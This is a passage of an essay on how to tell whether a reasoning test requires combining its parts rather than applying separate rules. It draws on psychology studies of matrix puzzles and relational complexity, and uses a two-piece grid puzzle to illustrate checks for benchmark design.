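The prefrontal patients could order as many as five names when the statements came in sequence, so the number of statements can't explain their failure. They also did better than the temporal patients on several memory tests, which makes a general decline unlikely. Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak found the same pattern on matrix puzzles, only some of which required people to combine two relations. Healthy people did well on both kinds of puzzle, so the results show that brain damage can remove an ability needed to combine relations, but not that most adults find combining them hard at this level.

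Their printed example of a scrambled problem also has a shortcut. It states that Fred is taller than Sam and then that Bob is taller than Fred. Someone can put Fred and Sam in order and then add Bob next to Fred, using one statement at a time. A longer problem can require combining two separate pairs, for example when A is taller than B, C is taller than D, and only the last statement connects B with C. By Halford and colleagues' definition, which assumes the easiest available strategy, the short scrambled problem is no more complex than the ordered one. Some of the patients' errors may have come from failing to find that strategy.

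Relational complexity also predicts performance in adults without brain damage. *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability*, a thesis on adult reasoning, reports that accuracy and response times varied reliably with relational complexity.

### Rules that create or remove each other's conditions

In the graph and height problems, people are given all the relations and have to interpret them. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, instead taught people separate rules and then tested them on combinations they had never seen, much as the word puzzles tested language models.

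Participants played workers in a car factory. Each of three machines changed one part of a car if the car met a condition and otherwise let it through unchanged. After watching nine cars pass through each machine, participants had to produce the car that would come out of two machines in a row. In one example, the first machine adds an oval window to a car without one, and the second paints the window green. In the opposite order, there is no window to paint when the car reaches the painting machine, so the car comes out with an unpainted window. Both rules depend on and change the same part of the car, so by the definitions used here this is an interacting task with a depth of two.

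| How the rules interact | Correct |
|---|---|
| The first rule creates the condition for the second | 85.8% |
| The same two rules in reverse | 86.3% |
| The first rule removes the condition for the second | 86.3% |
| The same two rules in reverse | 88.8% |

The differences between these conditions were not statistically significant. Linguists had predicted that some orders would be easier to learn, either because both rules apply or because the result makes clear which rules applied, but Zhou and colleagues found neither advantage.

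The average over all four was 86.8%, compared with 95.4% on single rules. The product baseline is 0.954², or about 91%, so people fell only about four points short of it. Even that gap may overstate how much combining the rules lowered accuracy, because participants had up to three tries at each single-rule problem and learned whether they were right, but got no feedback on the combinations. Example cars remained available throughout, so participants had little to remember. The sample was also selective, because it included only the 117 people who scored above 90% on a quiz about the game's instructions and left out the 79 who did not.

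When people made mistakes, they most often applied only one of the two rules or applied both in the wrong order. The language models in the word puzzles also tended to apply just one. Zhou and colleagues trained a small transformer on many tasks of this kind, and it reached nearly human accuracy.

The study included no pairs of independent rules, such as one for the window and one for the tyres, so it can't show whether interaction mattered. It does show that two interacting rules are well within most careful adults' ability. Together with the graph experiment, this suggests that difficulty depends more on how many things people have to relate at once than on whether the rules interact.

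### What the learner already knows

Sweller developed a similar idea for teaching, which he calls element interactivity. Someone learning a foreign language can memorise the word for "cat" without knowing the word for "dog". Learning a thousand such words is a lot of work, but it resembles a juxtaposed task because the words hardly interact and the learner can take them one at a time. Putting a five-word sentence in the right order involves little work, but the learner has to consider the verb, its tense, the subject and the object together, as in an interacting task.

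A single element for one person may be several for another. A fluent speaker doesn't assemble a common phrase from its parts, so the phrase has low element interactivity for that speaker and high for a beginner. Counting the elements in a textbook can't establish how much they interact for a given reader, because the count depends on what that reader has already learned to treat as one element.

Sweller raised this objection to relational complexity in another commentary on Halford and colleagues' article, though he acknowledged that it also applies to other theories. He argued that one would have to establish the solver's precise level of expertise before assigning a complexity to a problem. He rewrote the puzzle about Friday with numbers. If adding 5 to a number and then subtracting 2 gives 10, what is one more than the number? The answer is 8, and most people find this version much easier,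 although its structure is the same. Educated adults have practised manipulating numbers this way but have never needed to do it with days of the week.

He also cites work by Kotovsky and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs under fixed rules. Versions with identical logic but different cover stories varied in difficulty by a factor of 16, which no measure based only on a puzzle's logical structure can explain.

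In their reply, Halford and colleagues say that complexity has to be assessed from the processes people use at each step. This answers the objection in principle, but a researcher may have to watch people solve a problem before knowing how complex it is for them. If the researcher then infers high complexity from poor performance, the explanation becomes circular. The graph experiment avoids most of this difficulty by giving the same experienced readers both versions, with unfamiliar data they couldn't have learned to treat as single units.

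### More rules in a matrix puzzle

In a matrix puzzle, a person sees a grid of drawings with the last one missing and has to work out what belongs there. Psychologists often use these puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. The best-known set is Raven's Progressive Matrices.

A typical puzzle combines several rules. The number of dots might increase from one to three across each row, while each row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, all with the same shading. If the bottom row has a grey circle with one dot and a grey square with two, the missing drawing is a grey triangle with three. Someone who looked only at the dots could find "three" without noticing the shapes, so the rules are juxtaposed once the features are known.

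Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell published an influential analysis of Raven's puzzles in 1990. They recorded students' eye movements, errors and spoken reasoning, and found that puzzles became harder as the number of rules increased. Students worked in small steps, finding one regularity at a time. Carpenter and her colleagues also wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. They concluded that people differed mainly in their ability to find abstract relations and to keep track of many goals and partial results in working memory.

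This suggests that juxtaposed rules add more than trivial difficulty. The product baseline accounts for part of it, since a person who finds each rule 90% of the time should find all four rules in only 66% of four-rule puzzles. But the baseline doesn't explain what makes a rule easy or hard to find when others are present. In a crowded drawing, the solver also has to decide which parts of one cell correspond to which parts of the next, and a wrong match can hide a rule that would be obvious on its own.

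Even when rules are separate, some people, particularly those with low fluid intelligence, can repeat a rule correctly yet fail to follow it. Psychologists call this goal neglect. Bhandari and Duncan (2013), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, report that when a task's requirements can be divided into separate parts, neglect depends on the complexity of each part, not on the total complexity of the rules. We would expect this if people dealt with the parts one at a time.

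Yet in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) found that having more rules reduced performance in people with lower fluid intelligence, even though the rules were independent. Participants used the rules to look for targets and applied only one at a time. The two findings are compatible if separate rules are easy only for people who have managed to store them separately, but this explanation is a guess.

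### Puzzles that come already divided

Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) tested directly whether the difficult part of solving a matrix puzzle is dividing it up. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, they argue that fluid intelligence depends above all on breaking a complicated problem into easy pieces and attending to them one by one.

The puzzles had four cells, with the last one blank. Each drawing had three parts, and each part followed its own simple rule. For example, a part that was a circle in both top cells and a square in the bottom left should be a square in the blank cell. The combined layout showed all three parts in one matrix, as in an ordinary test, while the separated layout showed each part in its own matrix. In both layouts, people drew the complete answer in a single box.

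Drawing the answer removes other sources of difficulty. People who draw can draw one part, forget it and go on to the next, whereas people choosing among printed answers may have to remember the first two parts while working on the third. One of the experiments also had no time limit, so slow workers could finish.

Adults with low fluid intelligence still did badly on the combined puzzles, but their errors largely disappeared when they were given the parts separately. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes the divided problems as "trivially easy". *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), from the same institute, reports that scores on the modified test also correlated strongly with scores on a traditional intelligence test.

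Both layouts are juxtaposed tasks with the same three rules and the same answer. A person never needs one part to work out another, and the longest path through the puzzle is short. So a task whose rules don't interact can still be hard, even for people who can easily apply each rule.

Several people can solve a juxtaposed task without communicating, but only after someone has divided it. In the separated layout, the experimenter has already done this, so three people could take one matrix each. In the combined layout, someone has to notice that the drawing has three parts, match each part across the cells, and ignore the other two while working on it. If dividing the task is the hard step, the composite score measures it, and a test-setter who dismisses the puzzle because its rules don't interact will miss what people find difficult.

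### Repeating the experiment with children

*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10 in four Irish schools. Each child did ten puzzles in each layout, with no time limit. The researchers marked the three parts of every drawing separately, or 30 parts per layout.

| | Combined | Separated |
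|---|---|---|
| Parts correct | 56% | 89% |
| Drew the wrong one of the versions shown | 7.8 parts | 1.7 parts |
| Other drawing error | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Copied the third cell | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Left out a part | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Did not attempt | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Time before starting to draw | 11.5 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

The marking gives credit for each part, so the 33-point fall can't come from requiring three correct answers at once. If combining the parts in one drawing made no difference, the combined score should also have been 89%. Guessing may even make the fall look smaller than it is. If an unsure child picked at random between two versions of a part, lucky guesses would be about as common as wrong versions. Removing the lucky guesses would leave about 30% for combined puzzles and 83% for separated ones.

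The children failed even though the experimenter had guided them through practice puzzles one part at a time in both layouts and explained that the two kinds of puzzle were connected. Children who did the separated puzzles first did no better on the combined ones than children who started with the combined ones. Knowing that a drawing should be divided and having just practised on divided drawings apparently wasn't enough for them to divide a new one.

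Adults with low fluid intelligence had gained the most from the separated layout, but children with lower scores gained no more than other children. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that all children of this age, like low-scoring adults, seldom divide a puzzle without help, so the separated layout could help all of them.

The correlations are harder for Duncan's account to explain. Fluid reasoning scores accounted for 16% of the variation in the combined layout and 14% in the separated layout. If these scores mainly reflected the ability to divide a problem, the relationship should have weakened considerably once the experimenters had divided it. Scores near the maximum also usually weaken a correlation, which makes the 14% more surprising. Attention, motivation or understanding of the instructions might explain the 14%, but then they probably contribute to the combined score too.

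O'Brien and colleagues also can't rule out that the combined layout puts more demand on working memory or speed, even with drawing and unlimited time. They didn't compare drawing with multiple choice, so the benefit of dividing a puzzle might be larger or smaller in an ordinary test. The effect of the layout is the most secure finding in both age groups. It is less certain whether the ability to divide a puzzle explains differences in intelligence between people.

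Other researchers emphasise different abilities. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, treats representing relations as central, which is closer to Halford's view. Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, tracked the eye movements of children and adults and argue that people may do badly on matrix puzzles because they choose a poor strategy at the start or don't adapt it to the puzzle. These accounts overlap with Duncan's more than they conflict with it, because a solver has to relate the circle in one cell to the circle in the next to recognise them as one part, and looking at one part at a time is a strategy.

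### Which juxtaposed tests this defends

Duncan's result gives a reason to keep some juxtaposed tests, but only those in which the solver has to find the parts. One example is the puzzle that turned four letters into a grid of dots and asterisks. Models that struggled to find its rules could apply them once they had the rules in words. Something similar happened to people when the experimenters separated the parts of a drawing, though a model's trouble with columns of text may not have the same cause as a person's trouble with crowded shapes.

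That defence does not apply to a list of unrelated mathematics problems. The problems are numbered and each has its own question, so the person who wrote the list has already separated them, as the experimenters did with the separated matrices.

The defence is also limited for the matrix puzzles. Someone who divides a drawing into three parts has shown an ability that many people lack under test conditions, but has not had to work out what happens when one part changes another. Understanding a four-way interaction requires that, and experienced academics found it hard even when they could see all the relevant bars.

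## How to check whether a test requires its parts to be joined

Many people failed matrix puzzles whose rules never affected one another, so a low score doesn't show that a test requires its solver to reason across rules. Counting the rules doesn't show it either. Six checks do better, and a small puzzle is enough to try them on. A red piece and a blue piece stand on a grid with six grey cells:

| | A | B | C | D |
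|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | red | grey | | |
| **2** | grey | grey | | |
| **3** | | grey | grey | |
| **4** | | | grey | blue |

The puzzle lasts three turns. On each turn red moves one cell, then blue moves one cell, and the solver has to say where both pieces end up. The two versions differ by one word in each rule:

| | Juxtaposed | Interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Move right if red is on grey, otherwise down | Move right if blue is on grey, otherwise down |
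| Blue | Move left if blue is on grey, otherwise up | Move left if red is on grey, otherwise up |

In the interacting version, blue starts on white, so red moves down to A2. That cell is grey, so blue moves left to C4. C4 is also grey, so red moves right.

| Turn | Juxtaposed: red, blue | Interacting: red, blue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A1, D4 | A1, D4 |
| 1 | A2, D3 | A2, C4 |
| 2 | B2, D2 | B2, B4 |
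| 3 | C2, D1 | B3, A4 |

### 1. Draw the dependency graph

Both versions take six moves. In the juxtaposed version, each piece's three moves form a line, and no arrow connects the two lines. In the interacting version, all six moves form a single line. A task is juxtaposed if any correct method has a graph that splits into disconnected parts.

A connected graph is weaker evidence, because it describes one method and there may be a shorter one. Zhang and colleagues define a question's complexity as the length of its shortest correct solution, but note that finding this length is generally intractable. They call two questions independent if the shortest solution to the pair is as long as the separate shortest solutions combined. Since they can't measure this, they treat questions that draw on different mathematical concepts as independent. That works for unrelated problems in a list, but it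 would fail for an algebra problem whose answer supplies a length in a geometry problem.

In another of their tests, a model has to apply the same update up to 30 times. The researchers checked the questions for shortcuts, such as repeating values. If the values repeated every four updates, a solver could do two updates instead of 30.

### 2. Separate the solvers

The second check is to give each part to a different solver, without letting the solvers communicate, and then combine their answers. In the juxtaposed puzzle, one solver gets red's rule and another gets blue's. They answer C2 and D1, which earns full marks. In the interacting puzzle, red's solver can make the first move because blue's starting cell is visible, but then cannot know where blue went.

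The check works only if each solver sees only its own rule, since a solver with both rules can also work out the other piece's moves. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because the simplest way to run the check is to give each solver the whole prompt.

Solvers can also guess the right answer, B3. After red reaches A2, it has two moves left, and two of the four possible pairs lead there. The test-setter therefore has to run many grids and compare the solvers' score with the score from guessing. The disconnected-reasoning test for two-step questions hid facts in the same way, and models that had memorised the hidden fact could defeat it.

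Whether separate solvers get full marks also depends on what the examiner marks. In *PARALLELPROMPT*, Kolawole, Santhanam and colleagues (2025) looked for real chatbot requests that a system could split up and run in parallel, such as one for 10 different descriptions of a room. When GPT-4 worked on the parts separately, its answers lost little quality on reading questions but more on requests for several variations. This is probably because the variations are supposed to differ, so a good tenth description depends on the other nine. The researchers gave each separate run a different starting letter to keep the results distinct. The room task is therefore juxtaposed unless the examiner marks variety as well as the individual descriptions.

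### 3. Change an early value

Suppose D4, where blue starts, is grey instead of white:

| Final cells | Juxtaposed: red, blue | Interacting: red, blue |
|---|---|---|
| D4 white | C2, D1 | B3, A4 |
| D4 grey | C2, B3 | D1, C2 |

Changing one rule's input changes the correct answer in both versions, so the test-setter has to check whether the other rule's part of the answer changes too. For example, changing blue's starting cell moves red's final cell only in the interacting version. The effect of a single change may cancel out before the end, so it is worth trying several.

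A related fault is that a solver can sometimes skip a step and still answer an item correctly. If the task is to reverse a string of digits and then do something else to it, 1221 is a bad choice because it is the same when reversed, so a solver who forgets that step can still be right. For one of its comparisons, *When Skills Fail to Compose* avoids this by using only strings for which the input, the result of each operation alone, and the result of both operations all differ. The equivalent in the grid puzzle is to discard any grid on which the two versions have the same answer, since a solver could ignore the other piece on that grid and still be right.

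If a test passes this check, the right answer depends on the early value, but the solver may not have to calculate that value. For example, R-HORIZON's links between problems pass, but a solver who remembers the later problem's original number can skip the earlier problem.

### 4. Build a matched pair and vary the number of rules

The two grid puzzles have the same grid, the same number of words and moves, and the same form of answer. If a solver does worse on the interacting version, the amount of reading can't be the reason.

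Tests with more rules often have more interactions too, so a test-setter who wants to know which of the two causes trouble has to vary them separately. The four-piece versions add a green and a yellow piece with rules of the same form. In the juxtaposed version, each piece's rule refers to its own cell. In the interacting version, red's rule refers to yellow, blue's to red, green's to blue and yellow's to green. The scores here are invented:

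| | Rules refer to the piece's own cell | Rules refer to another piece's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 6 moves, longest path 3, score 90% | 6 moves, longest path 6, score 85% |
| Four pieces | 12 moves, longest path 3, score 81% | 12 moves, longest path 12, score 60% |

Doubling the pieces lowers the score by 9 points on the left and 25 on the right, but the 16-point difference overstates the effect of interaction. If each move stayed equally reliable, doubling the number of moves would square each score, giving 81% on the left (0.90²) and 72% on the right (0.85²). About 13 of the 25 points lost on the right are therefore expected from the extra moves alone. Only the other 12 suggest that longer chains of interaction cause additional errors.

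Matching is difficult because the interacting rules also make the solver look up another piece's cell, which might cause mistakes by itself. A chained version, in which red's rule refers to blue but blue's rule refers only to blue, can test for this. The solver still has to look up another piece, but the longest path stays at three moves. In this version, red ends on A4 and blue on D1.

A strong model that writes out its moves will probably get every version right at this size, so the test-setter needs longer games, which cause a different problem. If pieces that leave one edge come back on the opposite edge, a piece whose move depends only on its own cell must start repeating within 16 moves, because there are only 16 cells. Two interacting pieces have 256 joint positions and may take much longer to repeat. The juxtaposed version then has a shortcut that the interacting version lacks, so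 the two no longer require the same amount of work. A much larger grid avoids this.

Extra rules should also be of the same kind as the first ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 36 writing constraints, with up to 12 given at once, and found that compliance fell far less for some than for others as the number rose. If the added rules happen to be ones that models easily break, the drop in compliance will look like an effect of the number of rules.

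A test should also control for prompt length. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a test of programs that draw pictures from descriptions, compared prompts of 50 to 77 tokens at every level of difficulty. Performance on most skills still fell as the difficulty rose, so longer prompts couldn't explain the drop.

A two-by-two design needs many items. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculator for how many. By the standard formula, about 290 items of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 80% and 70%. Comparing two such differences, as the two-by-two design does, takes nearly 600 items in each of the four cells. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, which needs fewer items. The same method works for one solver on matched puzzles.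 If scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance and therefore the number of items.

### 5. Compare the score with the product baseline

The product baseline can be wrong even when a solver has no trouble combining anything. Suppose a model always gets half the items in a collection right and gets the other half right 60% of the time. Its average is 80%, so the baseline for pairs is 64%. But the score depends on how the test-setter pairs the items:

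| Pairing | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Like with like | half of (1 × 1) + half of (0.6 × 0.6) | 68% |
| Easy with hard | 1 × 0.6 | 60% |

A researcher who paired easy items with hard ones would report a shortfall of four points, and one who paired like with like would report a surplus of four. This happens because the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two success rates, which is −0.04 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Multiplying the success rates within each pair before averaging avoids this error.

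This doesn't help with correlated errors, which occur when the same cause spoils several parts of one attempt. A model that misreads the layout of a prompt may fail both parts, and so may a tired person. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If the whole is right only when every part is right, its success rate can't be higher than the weakest part's or lower than 1 minus the sum of the parts' failure rates.

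If two parts each succeed 80% of the time, the whole can succeed anywhere from 60% of the time, if the errors never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. The 64% baseline assumes that errors are independent, so a score of 61% could still come from parts that work as well together as alone. A score reliably below 60% shows that at least one part became less reliable in the composite task, though the cause could still be length or format. With ten parts at 95% each, the limits are 50% and 95%, so the 60% baseline depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

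Ceiling effects make the baseline too high. A solver that gets 100 single items out of 100 right has a baseline of 100% for composite tasks of any length. But a solver whose true success rate is 97% has about a 5% chance of getting that score, and should get all ten parts of a ten-part task right only 74% of the time. The test-setter would then mistake ordinary slips on the parts for a failure to combine them.

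Output limits can lower the composite score in a similar way. Under a limit of 10,000 tokens, a model that needs 6,000 per problem can finish one problem but not two. This may have affected the results of Liu and colleagues, whose pairs of unrelated problems shared one limit. With 32 attempts, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved both problems in 21.2% of pairs, compared with 28.4% for a model with 1.5 billion. When the second problem had its own limit, the larger model did better on it than the smaller one, 60.4% to 55.6%. The two procedures differ in other ways, so the shared limit may not be the cause. Reporting how many responses reached the limit would help settle such cases.

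### What psychometrics adds to the baseline

The product relies on an assumption that psychometricians, who study mental tests, call local independence. Items are locally independent if, among people of the same ability, the chance of any pair of scores is the product of the separate chances. *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, a study of a questionnaire used to predict reoffending, quotes this definition.

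The condition about equal ability matters because the product rule applies to each person, before any averaging over the group. Suppose half the people in a group always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time on each item. Then 68% of attempts at two items will get both right, just as with like-for-like pairing, although neither item affects the other. Multiplying the group's average success rate of 80% by itself would give 64%.

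*Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* lists several ways local independence can fail. People may learn from earlier items, items may have similar content, or a test-taker may run out of time and miss all the items at the end. A language model that reaches its output limit can miss the final items in the same way.

Other psychometric models describe items that require several skills. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* explains that in a conjunctive model, the learner needs every relevant ability. The alternative is a compensatory model, in which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

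One conjunctive model, by the psychologist Susan Embretson and a colleague, multiplies a person's chances of success on each component. In *Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning*, Ramírez, Jiménez and colleagues (2024) applied it to answers from 422 students on 27 figure puzzles built from five rules, such as rotating a figure or moving a point. They assumed two components, noticing changes in the whole figure and in its details. The model fitted better once they allowed for guessing and for differences in how sharply items separate strong solvers from weak ones.

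The DINA model, which Zhan, Jiao and Man (2017), in *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, describe, treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks:

P(correct) = g + (1 − s − g) × η.

Here η is 1 for a person with every required skill and 0 for anyone else, s is the chance of a slip, and g is the chance of a lucky guess. If s is 10% and g is 20%, a person with all the skills succeeds 90% of the time, and anyone else succeeds 20% of the time, no matter how many skills they lack.

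These models improve on a single average because they estimate each person's skills separately. But a good fit doesn't show that the skills interact. The juxtaposed grid puzzle requires both rules whenever the examiner asks for both final cells, so a conjunctive model should fit it too.

### Why ten linked answers are not ten pieces of evidence

Items that share material, such as ten questions about one passage, form a testlet. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, explain that treating these items as independent makes a test look more precise and reliable than it is. Chained problems can be an extreme case. If a mistake in the first of ten problems makes the other nine answers wrong, the ten wrong answers are evidence of only one mistake.

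If every pair of answers in a group of m has correlation ρ, the group gives about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. Ten answers count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1.

Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the ten versions of each problem gave 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore carry about as much information as 700 independent ones, so each group of ten counts for fewer than three independent answers. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

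Miller's adjustment for grouped questions needs a fairly large test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual confidence intervals fail for grouped questions in small tests, even with the adjustment, and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

The simplest remedy is to score a group of linked items as one item. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) shows how to find such groups in a science test. The researchers subtracted each student's predicted score on an item from the actual score, then correlated these differences between items. Three pairs had correlations stronger than 0.20, and the researchers merged each pair into one item with partial credit. Another item remained linked to several others for reasons they couldn't identify.

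The same statistic could reveal unexpected links in a composite test, but a leftover correlation doesn't prove that anyone had to reason across the items, because similar wording can also cause one. Lu and colleagues describe a second remedy, which keeps the items separate and adds a term for how well each person does on each group of items.

### 6. Test people under the same conditions

A human score can show whether a task is also hard for people, but only if people and machines have the same time, notes and tools. Published reports rarely give these details. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score and only one stated a time limit.

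People answered 960 such questions under different conditions. Their accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. On one of the ten benchmarks, the difference was 24 percentage points. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people did in the first condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the second, although the models and questions were the same.

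Giving people unlimited time doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, people with unlimited time scored 60.6% in Kang and colleagues' study, compared with 98.95% in the original report. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size display. Their items also offered only two answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

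*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that should be easy for people, controlled the conditions more closely. Four people attempted each task alone, with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator, code or web search, to match the models' conditions. They got 80.3% of answers right on the original 315 tasks and 90.8% on the 136 that the researchers kept. The second figure is higher partly because the researchers removed every task that fewer than three of the four people solved.

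The same people should solve both the parts and the whole of a composite test, because otherwise their compositionality gap can't be measured. In the grid puzzle, a person with paper can write down both cells after each move, as can a model that writes out its reasoning. A person who has to answer from memory is a better match for a model that must answer at once. If the model can run code, the person needs a computer and the skill to program it, because otherwise only the model has a tool.

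### When a juxtaposed test is the right choice

A juxtaposed test can still be worth keeping, since people give models plenty of juxtaposed work. Kolawole and colleagues inspected about 358,000 real prompts and found that roughly 10% contained sub-tasks that a system could run separately.

A juxtaposed test is the better choice for measuring sustained accuracy. The items should appear in a different order for each solver, so that a fall in accuracy towards the end can't come from harder items. Marking each part separately shows where the errors begin, which an all-or-nothing score can't show.

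A juxtaposed puzzle also suits the study of divided attention. In the grid puzzle, one group could finish all of red's moves before starting on blue's, while another alternated between them. Both groups would make the same six moves and reach the same answer. If the second group did worse, switching would have to be the cause, because there is nothing to combine. An interacting puzzle can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of combining, because its solver has to alternate.

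A juxtaposed test can also measure the ability to divide a problem into parts if it has a second version with the parts already separated, as in the experiments on matrix puzzles. Without that version, a low score could mean either that the solver failed to find the parts or that the parts were too hard.
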